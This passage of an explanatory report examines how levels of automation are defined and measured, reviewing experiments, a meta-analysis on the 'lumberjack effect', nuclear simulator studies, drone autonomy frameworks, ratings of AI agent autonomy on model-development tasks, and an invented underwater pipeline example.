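Even as defined, these levels don't consistently move from less automation to more. From level 3 to level 4, the computer starts to help generate options but does less of the implementing. From 6 to 7 and from 7 to 8, it also does more of one task and less of another.

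Thirty university students played a game in which boxes of different colours and sizes moved towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. The students earned rewards for eliminating boxes and received penalties for any that reached a deadline at the centre. Nobody could eliminate every box, so the students needed a plan.

Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation switched off three times at random moments, and the student had to play by hand for a minute. In the other two, the experimenters froze the game three times and asked questions to test whether the student had noticed the boxes, understood which ones mattered, and could foresee what would happen next.

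| Measure | Levels with the best results | Levels with worse results |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes dealt with | 2 and 3 | 1, and the levels where both generate options |
| Boxes missed | 7 and 8 | 1, where students missed the most |
| Recovery when the automation failed | Those where the student helped to implement | 3 and 8 |
| Understanding of priorities and progress | 6, 8, 9 and 10 | All the others |

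No single ordering of the ten levels fits all four rows. Level 3 is among the best for boxes dealt with but among the worst for recovery. At that level, students queued boxes for the computer to process, and Kaber and Endsley thought queuing drew the students' attention to future boxes and away from the failure in front of them. Level 2 also improved routine play, but students still picked the boxes one at a time.

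The result for generating options fits an ordered scale especially poorly, because students did worse when they and the computer generated options together than when either did so alone. Shared work falls between those two arrangements on the scale, so performance should fall between them too. Overload may explain the drop, since students who receive suggestions still have to think of their own plans and then compare the two.

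Who selected the option made little difference to the score. But when the computer selected it, the students reported a lower workload and understood the situation better. So taking a decision away from people doesn't always make them less aware of the situation.

In an experiment published in 2000, Kaber, Onal and Endsley found a different pattern for a different job, remotely operating a simulated robot. Higher levels improved routine work somewhat and lowered the workload, but they also reduced situation awareness and made people perform worse when they had to take over by hand. Participants had only one task in each experiment, so distraction by other work can't explain why awareness moved in opposite directions.

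### Ranking the results of 18 experiments

Individual experiments of this kind are small and their results conflict, so Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 of them in 2014. They were testing Wickens's prediction that a higher degree of automation (DOA) helps with routine work but makes failures worse. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

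The team ranked manual work 0 and the automated conditions in each experiment from 1 upwards by their degree of automation, which combines level and stage. They could not rank a high level at an early stage against a low level at a later one. They reported that none of the 18 experiments contained such a pair, although levels 3 and 4 in Endsley and Kaber's list look like one.

They ranked the results too. Two conditions received different ranks only if the original experiment had found a statistically significant difference between them, and otherwise they tied. The team then compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two orders agree. To calculate it, take every pair of conditions and ask whether the one with more automation also had the higher result. If C pairs agree, D pairs disagree and there are no ties:

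τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Four conditions make six pairs. If the result rises at every step, all six pairs agree with the order of the levels and tau is 1. If the two middle results swap places, five pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. If the result falls at every step, tau is −1.

Tau needs a correction when there are ties. Suppose an experiment compares three aids, and only the most automated one differs from the others. Two pairs agree and one is tied, so the corrected formula gives 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82. That figure appears several times in the meta-analysis because tau can take only a small number of values when there are so few conditions.

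Tau suits levels of automation because it uses only their order, so it can't show whether performance changes by the same amount from each level to the next. Suppose operators at four levels, from lowest to highest, take 12, 19, 26 and 33 seconds to respond to a failure in one experiment, and 12, 14, 31 and 33 seconds in another. Tau is 1 in both, although the response time rises by 7 seconds at every step in the first experiment and by 2, 17 and 2 seconds in the second.

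These were the main averages:

| Measure | Number of experiments | Average tau | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 | Better work |
| Performance by hand after a failure | 9 | −0.34 | Worse work |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | Less effort |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Less awareness |

The gain in routine work is the most consistent result, since routine work got worse with more automation in only one of the 16 experiments. Results for awareness and failures varied more than their averages suggest. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two. Still, in eight of the nine experiments that measured both routine work and failures, automation had a better effect on routine work than on performance during failures. In the ninth, it had no detectable effect on either.

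The workload result is weaker than the meta-analysis's p value of 0.056 suggests. With 12 experiments, the listed t value of −1.28 corresponds to a one-sided p of about 0.11. One of the 12 coefficients may also have the wrong sign. The meta-analysis gives a tau of 0.80 for Endsley and Kaber's game, meaning that workload rose strongly with automation, but their summary reports a lower workload when the computer selected the options. If that coefficient should be negative, the average becomes −0.38 instead of −0.24, which would strengthen the case that automation reduces workload.

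The ranking method also counts every non-significant difference as a tie. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so a tau of zero often means only that the researchers couldn't detect a difference. The method ignores the size of significant differences, so a difference of half a second counts the same as one of half a minute.

### The step from analysing to choosing

Six of the experiments compared automation that analyses information with automation that also selects actions. For example, one medical program might show a doctor the likely diagnosis, while another also recommends a treatment. Across these six, the average tau for routine performance was 0.68. For performance by hand after the automation failed, it was −0.90, compared with −0.34 across all the experiments.

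Onnasch's team suggested that this happens because of the generation effect, in which people remember and understand things better when they produce them themselves. A doctor who chooses each treatment has to keep thinking about the patient's condition. If a program chooses for her and then stops working, she has to catch up on the patient's condition before she can choose a treatment herself.

This would mean that the steps between levels are unequal, at least when measured by how well people cope with failures. A designer could add a good deal of automation that gathers and analyses information with little effect on how well people cope, then find that they cope much worse after the next step. Wickens expected a sudden change of this kind.

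However, the two averages don't show how large the jump is. A tau of −0.90 means that performance fell more consistently than with a tau of −0.34, but tau doesn't measure how many seconds or errors the failure added. To measure the steps, researchers would have to compare the original scores at neighbouring levels.

The evidence for the jump is also weaker than the count of six experiments suggests. Only two of the six contributed a figure for manual performance after a failure, and the same three researchers in Berlin ran both. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) compared three aids and had a tau of −0.82. The other experiment, from 2011, had a tau of −1. Without these two, the average tau shrinks from −0.34 across nine experiments to −0.17 across the remaining seven. The two experiments may well have found a real effect, but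 other laboratories need to repeat the result before designers treat the boundary as established.

Driving research also points to a jump, but in a different place. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving*, a 2014 review, compared adaptive cruise control with automation that does most of the driving. It concluded that the two are "markedly different", because a driver using cruise control must still watch the road, while one in a highly automated car can turn to something else. Drivers who did so lost awareness. The important change was that drivers could look away, which doesn't match the boundary between analysing and choosing.

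The meta-analysis gives little support to the popular rule that medium levels of automation are best. On average, more automation improved performance in routine work but worsened it after the automation failed, so no medium level gave the benefits without some of the harm. Onnasch's team advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if their ability to take over manually is a serious concern.

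Whether that advice is worth following depends on how much time the automation saves when it works, how much it adds when it fails, and how often it fails. Suppose a program that selects actions saves an operator two minutes on each task when it works, but adds 58 minutes when it fails. It breaks even if it fails once in 30 tasks, because the 29 successes save 58 minutes. A designer needs those times and the failure rate to decide, and a rank correlation doesn't include them.

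### Few professionals among the participants

Jamieson and Skraaning objected that the meta-analysis says little about complex workplaces. By their count, only four of the 18 experiments had participants who weren't students:

| Experiment | Participants | Routine performance | Performance by hand after a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calhoun and colleagues, 2009 | Military staff with no expertise in the task | −0.82 | – | 0 |
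| Cummings and Mitchell, 2007 | Serving military staff with some relevant expertise | 0 | – | 0 |
| Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005 | Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sarter and Schroeder, 2001 | Airline pilots | 1 | – | – |

The four experiments produced 12 coefficients, including those for workload and secondary tasks, and ten of them were zero. The pilots' result supports the predicted gain in routine work, but the result from Calhoun's team contradicts that prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that leaving these experiments out would probably improve the meta-analysis's predictions, but only for laboratory tasks that students can learn in a few hours.

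They are right that the meta-analysis contains little evidence about professionals. The effects it recorded as zero are weaker evidence that levels have no effect on them. Calhoun's team had six participants, and Cummings and Mitchell had three at each level. Metzger and Parasuraman had 20 controllers, who tended to do better by hand than with an unreliable aid, but the meta-analysis recorded this difference as zero because its p value was 0.14.

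The US nuclear regulator has compared students with trained operators in its own simulator research, and *Novices as models of expert operators* reports evidence that students can stand in for trained operators on questions about workload. Results from students are harder to apply to taking over from failed automation. A student in an experiment has perhaps an hour of practice at doing the task by hand, whereas a pilot has years of it but may have lost some of the skill since. The experiment could therefore overstate or understate the difficulty of taking over.

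### Four studies in nuclear simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning had their own data from simulated nuclear plants, mostly from the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Their 2018 paper, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, described four studies that had gradually turned them against levels.

In the most automated study, from 2009, the automation took a plant from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers expected crews to lose track of what the plant was doing. They searched the performance data, videos and interviews for signs of this and found 17 probable cases, but when plant experts examined those cases, they didn't find the predicted decline.

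In another study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer sorted six realistic scenarios by level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the sorting against records of what the automation had done. They counted its actions, added up how long those actions lasted, and subtracted the work that operators had taken over by hand. Different formulas ranked the scenarios differently, and almost any classification was possible. The control-bits formula had a similar problem, because the choice of exponents decided which robot was more autonomous.

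The other two studies were controlled experiments on computerised procedures. In a nuclear plant, operators follow written instructions for tests and emergencies, and a computer can display the steps, check the plant's readings or carry out some steps itself. In the earlier experiment, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after failures. The participants worked alone and were mostly engineers, although a table in the same presentation lists them as licensed operators. Judging by the reported statistics, there were only about six.

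*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) gives the full report of the later and more important experiment. Eight crews of licensed operators tested a plant's pressure relief system in a full-scale simulator, using procedures at four levels, from manual to highly automated. During the work, a valve failed to close, and the crew had to notice and deal with it.

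The lumberjack effect implies that crews at higher levels of automation should have had a lower workload and less awareness, and should have handled the fault worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found that the level of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how the crews handled the fault, and that awareness rose with automation.

They described the effect on awareness as large. Its size was 0.30 on a measure called partial eta-squared, for which researchers often count anything above 0.14 as large. But that figure came with a test for a straight-line trend. The overall comparison of the four levels was only on the edge of statistical significance, with F(3, 63) = 2.68 and a p value of 0.05. The usual formula converts that into a much smaller effect:

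partial eta-squared = (3 × 2.68) / (3 × 2.68 + 63) = 0.11

A standard test for a straight-line trend also gives the four levels evenly spaced weights, such as −3, −1, 1 and 3. Two critics of levels therefore seem to have based their most striking result on a test that treats the steps as equal. The test can detect a general rise in awareness, but a positive result doesn't prove that each step raised awareness by the same amount.

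The operators themselves, however, reported poorer cooperation with the automation at higher levels (effect size 0.41) and more of the difficulties that people have when they are out of the control loop (0.20). Jamieson and Skraaning marked the second result as support for the lumberjack effect.

### Whether the experiment tested the prediction

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. Their most serious objection was that a valve had broken while the procedure system kept working, whereas the lumberjack effect is about people losing automation they rely on. A system that helps a crew manage faults could reasonably improve their handling of a broken valve, and more automation might make it more helpful.

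The objection is correct about the narrow prediction. The experiment is still relevant to control rooms, where the automation often works while something else goes wrong. If automated procedures made crews passive, the crews might have been slow to notice the valve. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that the procedures have this effect, but it can't show how the crews would have coped if the procedure system had skipped a step or shut down.

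The dispute about awareness depends on how Jamieson and Skraaning measured it. After each scenario, their questionnaire asked operators which plant readings had been important. Wickens and colleagues argued that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. She might also answer correctly from general knowledge of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning responded that the questionnaire had detected differences between scenarios in an earlier Halden experiment on teamwork. That suggests it measures something useful, but probably not what an operator knew when the valve failed, because by the end of a scenario she has had time to work out what happened.

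The small sample also means that the null results don't rule out a real difference. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two levels has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is somewhat larger than its standard deviation across crews. Automation could slow crews noticeably by less than that. And because all the scenarios involved a relief valve that stayed open, the later ones may not have surprised the crews.

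Wickens and colleagues also objected that the experiment didn't measure routine performance, so nobody could compare routine gains with losses after a failure. They thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed the operators' ratings too quickly. The ratings deserve some weight, because experienced operators may recognise a risk that a few scenarios don't trigger. But people can dislike a system that does them no harm, and eight crews' opinions can't replace evidence that they performed worse.

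In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each objection and still warned designers that the lumberjack effect lacks support in complex workplaces.

Supporters and critics of the lumberjack effect are both right about the weaknesses in each other's evidence. Most of the support for the effect comes from students doing laboratory tasks, and the automated aid never failed in the best-known experiment against it. Wickens and colleagues concede that whether the effect applies to complex workplaces "remains an open issue". They add that accident reports often mention lost awareness, which is a good reason to take the risk seriously. But these reports leave out the flights on which the same automation prevented a mistake, so they can't show whether moving up a level does more harm than good.

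A designer can't predict the effect of a new control room system from its level, because the correlations come from different people doing simpler work. She also can't cite the nuclear experiment as proof that crews will cope when the system itself fails. She has to test her own system with its own operators, including when she deliberately makes it fail.

A better experiment would test enough professional crews, measure their performance during both routine work and failures, and question them about the plant's current state while they work. The aid would have to fail, preferably just once, since people watch more closely after they have seen a failure. Operators should also have a second task, because they are most likely to stop paying attention to automation when other work competes for it. *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure*, a 2025 study of workload and trust, combines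 such a task with an emergency procedure in a simulated nuclear plant.

### AI that is sometimes wrong

Many AI assistants fail by giving some wrong advice while they keep running, rather than by switching off. This makes the failure harder to study and possibly more dangerous, since the user gets no signal that she needs to take over.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study that linked inaccurate AI to bad decisions by the people using it. The researchers argue that high-stakes organisations such as hospitals and airlines can't rely on an accurate algorithm and a short training course. They want testers to evaluate the people and the algorithm together, including in cases where the algorithm performs well, moderately and badly.

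Those tests vary only the quality of the advice, so they don't show whether people cope worse at higher levels of automation. Testers could vary both. One group of nurses might see an AI's analysis of a patient's readings, while another also receives a recommended treatment, and each group would work with accurate and inaccurate versions. If the inaccurate versions cause 5 per cent more mistakes in the first group and 20 per cent more in the second, the hospital learns how much more the AI's errors affect nurses on its own wards when it also recommends a treatment. It would need a separate comparison to measure the effect of the next step up in automation.

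## One system described by each method

A hospital can test how a level of automation affects its nurses only if people agree on its system's level. They often disagree, sometimes because the scale has no clear place for the system and sometimes because they interpret the scale differently.

### Ten frameworks and six unmanned aircraft

In a review published in 2014, Clothier, Williams and Perez tried ten frameworks for classifying autonomy on the same six unmanned aircraft. Gyagenda and Roth report that four of the ten could classify all six aircraft, and only one did so without ambiguity. Even that one did not distinguish between an aircraft that could act unsupervised, one that could act only under supervision, and one that a person flew entirely by remote control.

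That failure matters more than the ambiguity of the others, because a scale with only one level would classify every aircraft unambiguously but give no information about any of them.

The ten frameworks included NIST's ALFUS and a chart that Clough drew up at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in 2002. *Current Advancements on Autonomous Mission Planning and Management Systems* (2020) explains that Clough's chart puts a radio-controlled drone at level 0, one that carries out a pre-planned mission at level 1, and one that can switch between prepared plans at level 2. Levels 3 to 5 cover coping with faults and unexpected events. Each level adds functions to the one below, but a drone can skip a step. One that can land safely after an engine fails but has only one plan meets part of level 3 without meeting level 2, so two careful reviewers could place it differently.

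Six aircraft are too few to estimate how often frameworks fail in general, and some frameworks may do better on the vehicles their designers had in mind. That would be of little help to anyone who wants to reuse a scale elsewhere. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) warns that levels defined for one environment may not clearly map onto another.

### Seven drones and five formulas

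Replacing levels with scores doesn't remove the disagreement. *Methods for Combining and Representing Non-Contextual Autonomy Scores for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Hertel, Donald and colleagues, 2021) compares seven small drones on ten features, including flight time, range, number of sensors and number of pre-programmed behaviours. It combines the features into a score in five ways. Four add the features, each using a different method to convert minutes, metres and grams to a common scale, and the fifth multiplies them.

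All five formulas put the same drone, labelled E, in first place. But when the ten features had equal weights, drone B came second by one formula, sixth by another and last by the other three. One advantage of the product formula is that changing metres to kilometres can't alter its ranking. The ranking still depends on the weights, and B rose from seventh to fourth under that formula when the researchers replaced equal weights with their own.

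These scores rate a drone's equipment and software, not how it divides work with its operator. The older method that Hertel and colleagues were improving covered both by adding the equipment score to a level of autonomy from 0 to 3. They objected that the two numbers measure very different things, and their own figures bear this out:

| Equipment score | Drone B (level 1) | Drone F (level 0) | Higher total |
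|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, after dividing each feature by its maximum | 1 + 0.17 = 1.17 | 0 + 0.39 = 0.39 | B |
| Product | 1 + 2.29 = 3.29 | 0 + 3.81 = 3.81 | F |

F has the better equipment score in both rows. One level counts for more than that advantage in the first row and less in the second, and the only reason for the difference is that the product happens to give larger numbers.

### Nine people and one rubric

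*ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a language model from two Chinese institutes, is a rare record of several people applying the same levels to the same work. Nine core contributors to the model rated how autonomously AI agents worked on 11 kinds of task. At L1 the AI helps with single steps, and at L2 it carries out procedures that people have specified. At L3 it adapts routine work but needs approval for consequential decisions. At L4 it plans and carries out work toward goals that people set, and at L5 it also chooses the research goals.

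The table shows how many of the nine chose each level, and the level that the team then agreed on:

| Task | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Agreed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | – | 4 | 5 | – | – | L3 |
| Data acquisition | 1 | 2 | – | 6 | – | L3 |
| Synthetic data generation | – | – | 8 | 1 | – | L3 |
| Model architecture design | 2 | 6 | 1 | – | – | L2 |
| Learning algorithm design | 2 | 5 | 2 | – | – | L2 |
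| Experimentation and monitoring | – | – | 1 | 7 | 1 | L4 |
| Operator design (low-level computing routines) | – | – | 3 | 6 | – | L3 |
| Training and inference framework design | – | 4 | 5 | – | – | L3 |
| Resource platform management | – | 1 | 2 | 6 | – | L3 |
| Model evaluation | 1 | – | 1 | 7 | – | L3 |
| Deployment engineering | – | 1 | – | 8 | – | L4 |

The nine contributors disagreed about every task. Their ratings spanned two levels for four tasks, three levels for five tasks, and four levels for data acquisition and model evaluation. Two contributors picked at random would give the same task the same level about 53 per cent of the time.

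Data acquisition is the oddest case. The team agreed on L3, which is close to the average of its members' ratings, 3.2, although none of them had chosen it. At L3, the AI looks for new sources of data but refers those that need authorisation or serious money to a person. Six contributors thought the AI already worked more independently than this, and three thought it only followed fixed lists or helped with single steps.

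For three other tasks, the team also settled on L3 although six or seven of the nine had chosen L4. The team may have been cautious, or people may have changed their minds when they talked. Either way, a manager asking whether the AI needs approval for consequential decisions would get a different answer from the agreed levels than from most of the people doing the work.

Some of the spread comes from how strictly people judge. One contributor gave the highest rating, or tied for it, on all 11 tasks, and another gave the lowest or tied for it on eight. Comparing tasks within each person's ratings avoids this problem, and all nine contributors rated experimentation above both model architecture design and learning algorithm design. The order of very different tasks was therefore much more reliable than the level assigned to any one task. *ZGCM-1* warns that the rubric is ordinal and that small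 differences between average ratings have no meaning.

The contributors rated their own workflow, and they may have had different parts of each task in mind. Outsiders working from the same records might agree more closely, although Cihon's three researchers all read the same code and still disagreed about a lot.

### A vehicle that inspects a pipeline

An invented example makes it easier to compare the methods, because everyone can agree on the facts. An underwater vehicle spends ten hours following a pipeline and makes 200 decisions:

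- It adjusts its route 190 times and reports each change afterwards, which is level 7 on Sheridan's scale.
- It finds 4 possible faults and suggests a reading of each, such as "corrosion", which a person accepts or rejects. This is level 4.
- It proposes closing a valve 6 times, and closes it only if a person approves. This is level 5.

No single level describes the vehicle. Level 7 is correct for 95 per cent of its decisions, but readers given only that number would think the vehicle closes valves without asking. If it were rated at level 5, which is correct for the valves, they would think a person approves every turn. The International Maritime Organization, whose framework has four degrees of autonomy, similarly recognises that a ship may operate at more than one of them during a voyage, according to the National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020).

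Someone who insists on one number might average the levels:

(190 × 7 + 4 × 4 + 6 × 5) / 200 = 6.88

This average assumes that the steps between levels are equal, and it barely changes with how the valves are controlled. If the owners let the vehicle close all six valves without approval, at level 7, the mean rises to 6.94. If they keep the approvals but send the vehicle along a pipeline with stronger currents, where it makes 390 route adjustments instead of 190, the mean also rises to 6.94, even though only the first change removes a person from the most dangerous decisions in the job.

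### How much the 5 per cent matters

A person decides in 10 of the 200 cases, so the human-decision rate is 5 per cent. Every case has equal weight in this rate, whether it involves a valve or a small turn to the left.

Perez, Clothier and Williams (2013), in *Risk-management of UAS Robust Autonomy for Integration into Civil Aviation Safety Frameworks*, propose a way to judge unmanned aircraft that gives serious outcomes more weight. Engineers estimate the probability of each outcome, both in normal conditions and when something such as a sensor or the communication link fails. They then use a loss function, which assigns a cost to each outcome. A simple version for the pipeline, with invented figures, looks like this:

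| Decision | Number | Chance of a mistake | Cost of a mistake | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route adjustments | 190 | 1% | £1,000 | £1,900 |
| Readings of faults | 4 | 5% | £200,000 | £40,000 |
| Valve closures | 6 | 2% | £500,000 | £60,000 |

The vehicle looks almost independent if we only count its decisions, but the ten that involve a person account for 98 per cent of the risk (£100,000 of £101,900).

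Real agents can be similarly lopsided. In Anthropic's study, only 0.8 per cent of tool calls were irreversible, so they would barely affect an average over all the calls. Irreversible actions aren't always serious, since sending an email to a customer counts as one.

The rate also doesn't measure how detailed the person's instructions must be, which the law school at the University of Queensland gives as another way to judge an aircraft's autonomy. For the route, the operator only has to name the pipeline, but she has to consider each valve separately.

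Her employer also can't plan her day from the rate alone, because her decisions won't be evenly spaced. Ten decisions in ten hours is one an hour, so if each takes her five minutes, she could apparently look after 12 such vehicles. But a suspected leak might require a reading and two valve closures within a few minutes, and she can't give them proper attention if another vehicle detects a leak at the same time.

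### Where the person enters and what she must know

A profile across the four stages shows where in each job the person has a part:

| Stage | Route | Possible faults | Valves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Vehicle | Vehicle | Vehicle |
| Analysing it | Vehicle | Vehicle suggests, person decides | Uses the reading of the fault |
| Selecting an action | Vehicle | – | Vehicle proposes, person approves |
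| Carrying it out | Vehicle | – | Vehicle |

The profile shows which stage of the work each level applies to, which the levels alone do not. Levels 4 and 5 are next to each other on the scale, but here they apply to different stages. The person judges what is wrong with the pipe when she reads a fault, and what to do about it when she approves a closure.

The entry for analysis in the valve column shows a weakness in the design. If she accepts "corrosion" when the pipe is cracked, the vehicle may propose the wrong valve. She will consider that proposal with the wrong fault in mind, so her approval is a poor check on her earlier mistake.

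To fix this, a designer can draw up a dependency table:

| Job | What she must see | What she must be able to predict | What she must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Which stretches of pipe the vehicle has inspected | Where it will go next | The route, so that it can return to a stretch it missed |
| Possible faults | The original images and measurements, as well as the suggestion | Whether another pass would give a clearer picture | The reading, or the number of passes |
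| Valves | The current pressure, the position of the valve and the evidence for the fault | What closing it will do to the flow, and how long the vehicle will wait for her | The choice of valve, and whether to reopen it |

The last row shows why an "approve" button isn't enough. If the screen shows only "Close valve 3?", she has the authority that level 5 requires but no good basis for deciding. If it also shows her the evidence for the fault again, she may notice a reading she got wrong.

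The first row means the risk calculation needs correcting. A wrong turn seemed to cost £1,000, mostly in lost time, but it can also take the vehicle past a damaged stretch without inspecting it. The vehicle would then suggest no reading for anyone to see. Suppose this happens in one route error out of 20 and costs £200,000, as much as a misread fault. The average route error now costs £11,000, and the expected cost of all route adjustments rises to £20,900. The ten human decisions still account for most of the risk, but their share falls from 98 to 83 per cent.

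### Choosing a method for a purpose

A legal threshold is either met or not. The Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2025), a consultation by the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, explains that a drone operation is legally "autonomous" if the remote pilot can't intervene. "Highly automated" has no legal definition. The distinction affects who is responsible for an accident, and the Commission's *Aviation autonomy final report summary* (2026) calls for legal mechanisms to attribute civil and criminal liability when remotely piloted or autonomous flights go wrong.

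Under a similar rule at sea, the pipeline vehicle would not count as autonomous as long as its operator could intervene, just like a vehicle she steered by hand. Nawaz (2024), in *Regulating Autonomy in Civilian Drones*, criticises the EU's all-or-nothing definition for ignoring the levels in between and argues that it holds back better safety rules. The pipeline's owner could avoid some of this by applying the threshold to a decision instead of the vehicle, so that no valve closes without a person's approval.

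To follow a trend, people need a measure that means the same thing from year to year. The overall human-decision rate does not, because it would fall from 5 to 2.5 per cent in the year with stronger currents even though the vehicle and its operator divided the work as before. The share of valve closures that needed approval would stay at six out of six unless the owners changed the arrangement.

Hertel and colleagues found that the ranking of their drones below first place depended on the formula, and buyers who compare products face the same problem. Product names are no more reliable, since *Defining AI Agents* points out that sellers and researchers may use "agent" for a system that calls tools, one that pursues a goal over many steps, or one that adapts over time, and each needs different tests. EU Drone Port, reporting on a document for drone regulators, also notes the difficulty of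 fitting such varied systems into one scheme of levels. It is safer to use the same pipeline for two vehicles, compare their profiles stage by stage, and list their error rates separately.

Only the dependency table is detailed enough for designing an interface. The main danger is that designers will treat it as complete. If they had left out the route because the vehicle handles it alone, the operator could not have noticed the stretches the vehicle missed.

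| Purpose | Most useful method | For the pipeline vehicle | Error it invites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal threshold | An ordered level for one named decision | No valve closure above level 5 | Treating everything on the same side of the line as alike |
| Trend over time | A count or share within one kind of decision | Share of valve closures that need approval | Mistaking a change in the work for a change in autonomy |
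| Comparison of products | A stage profile, with performance on the same task alongside | Two vehicles on the same pipeline | Adding the parts into one score whose ranking depends on the weights |
| Interface design | A dependency table | The evidence the operator sees before she approves | Assuming that the list of needs is complete |
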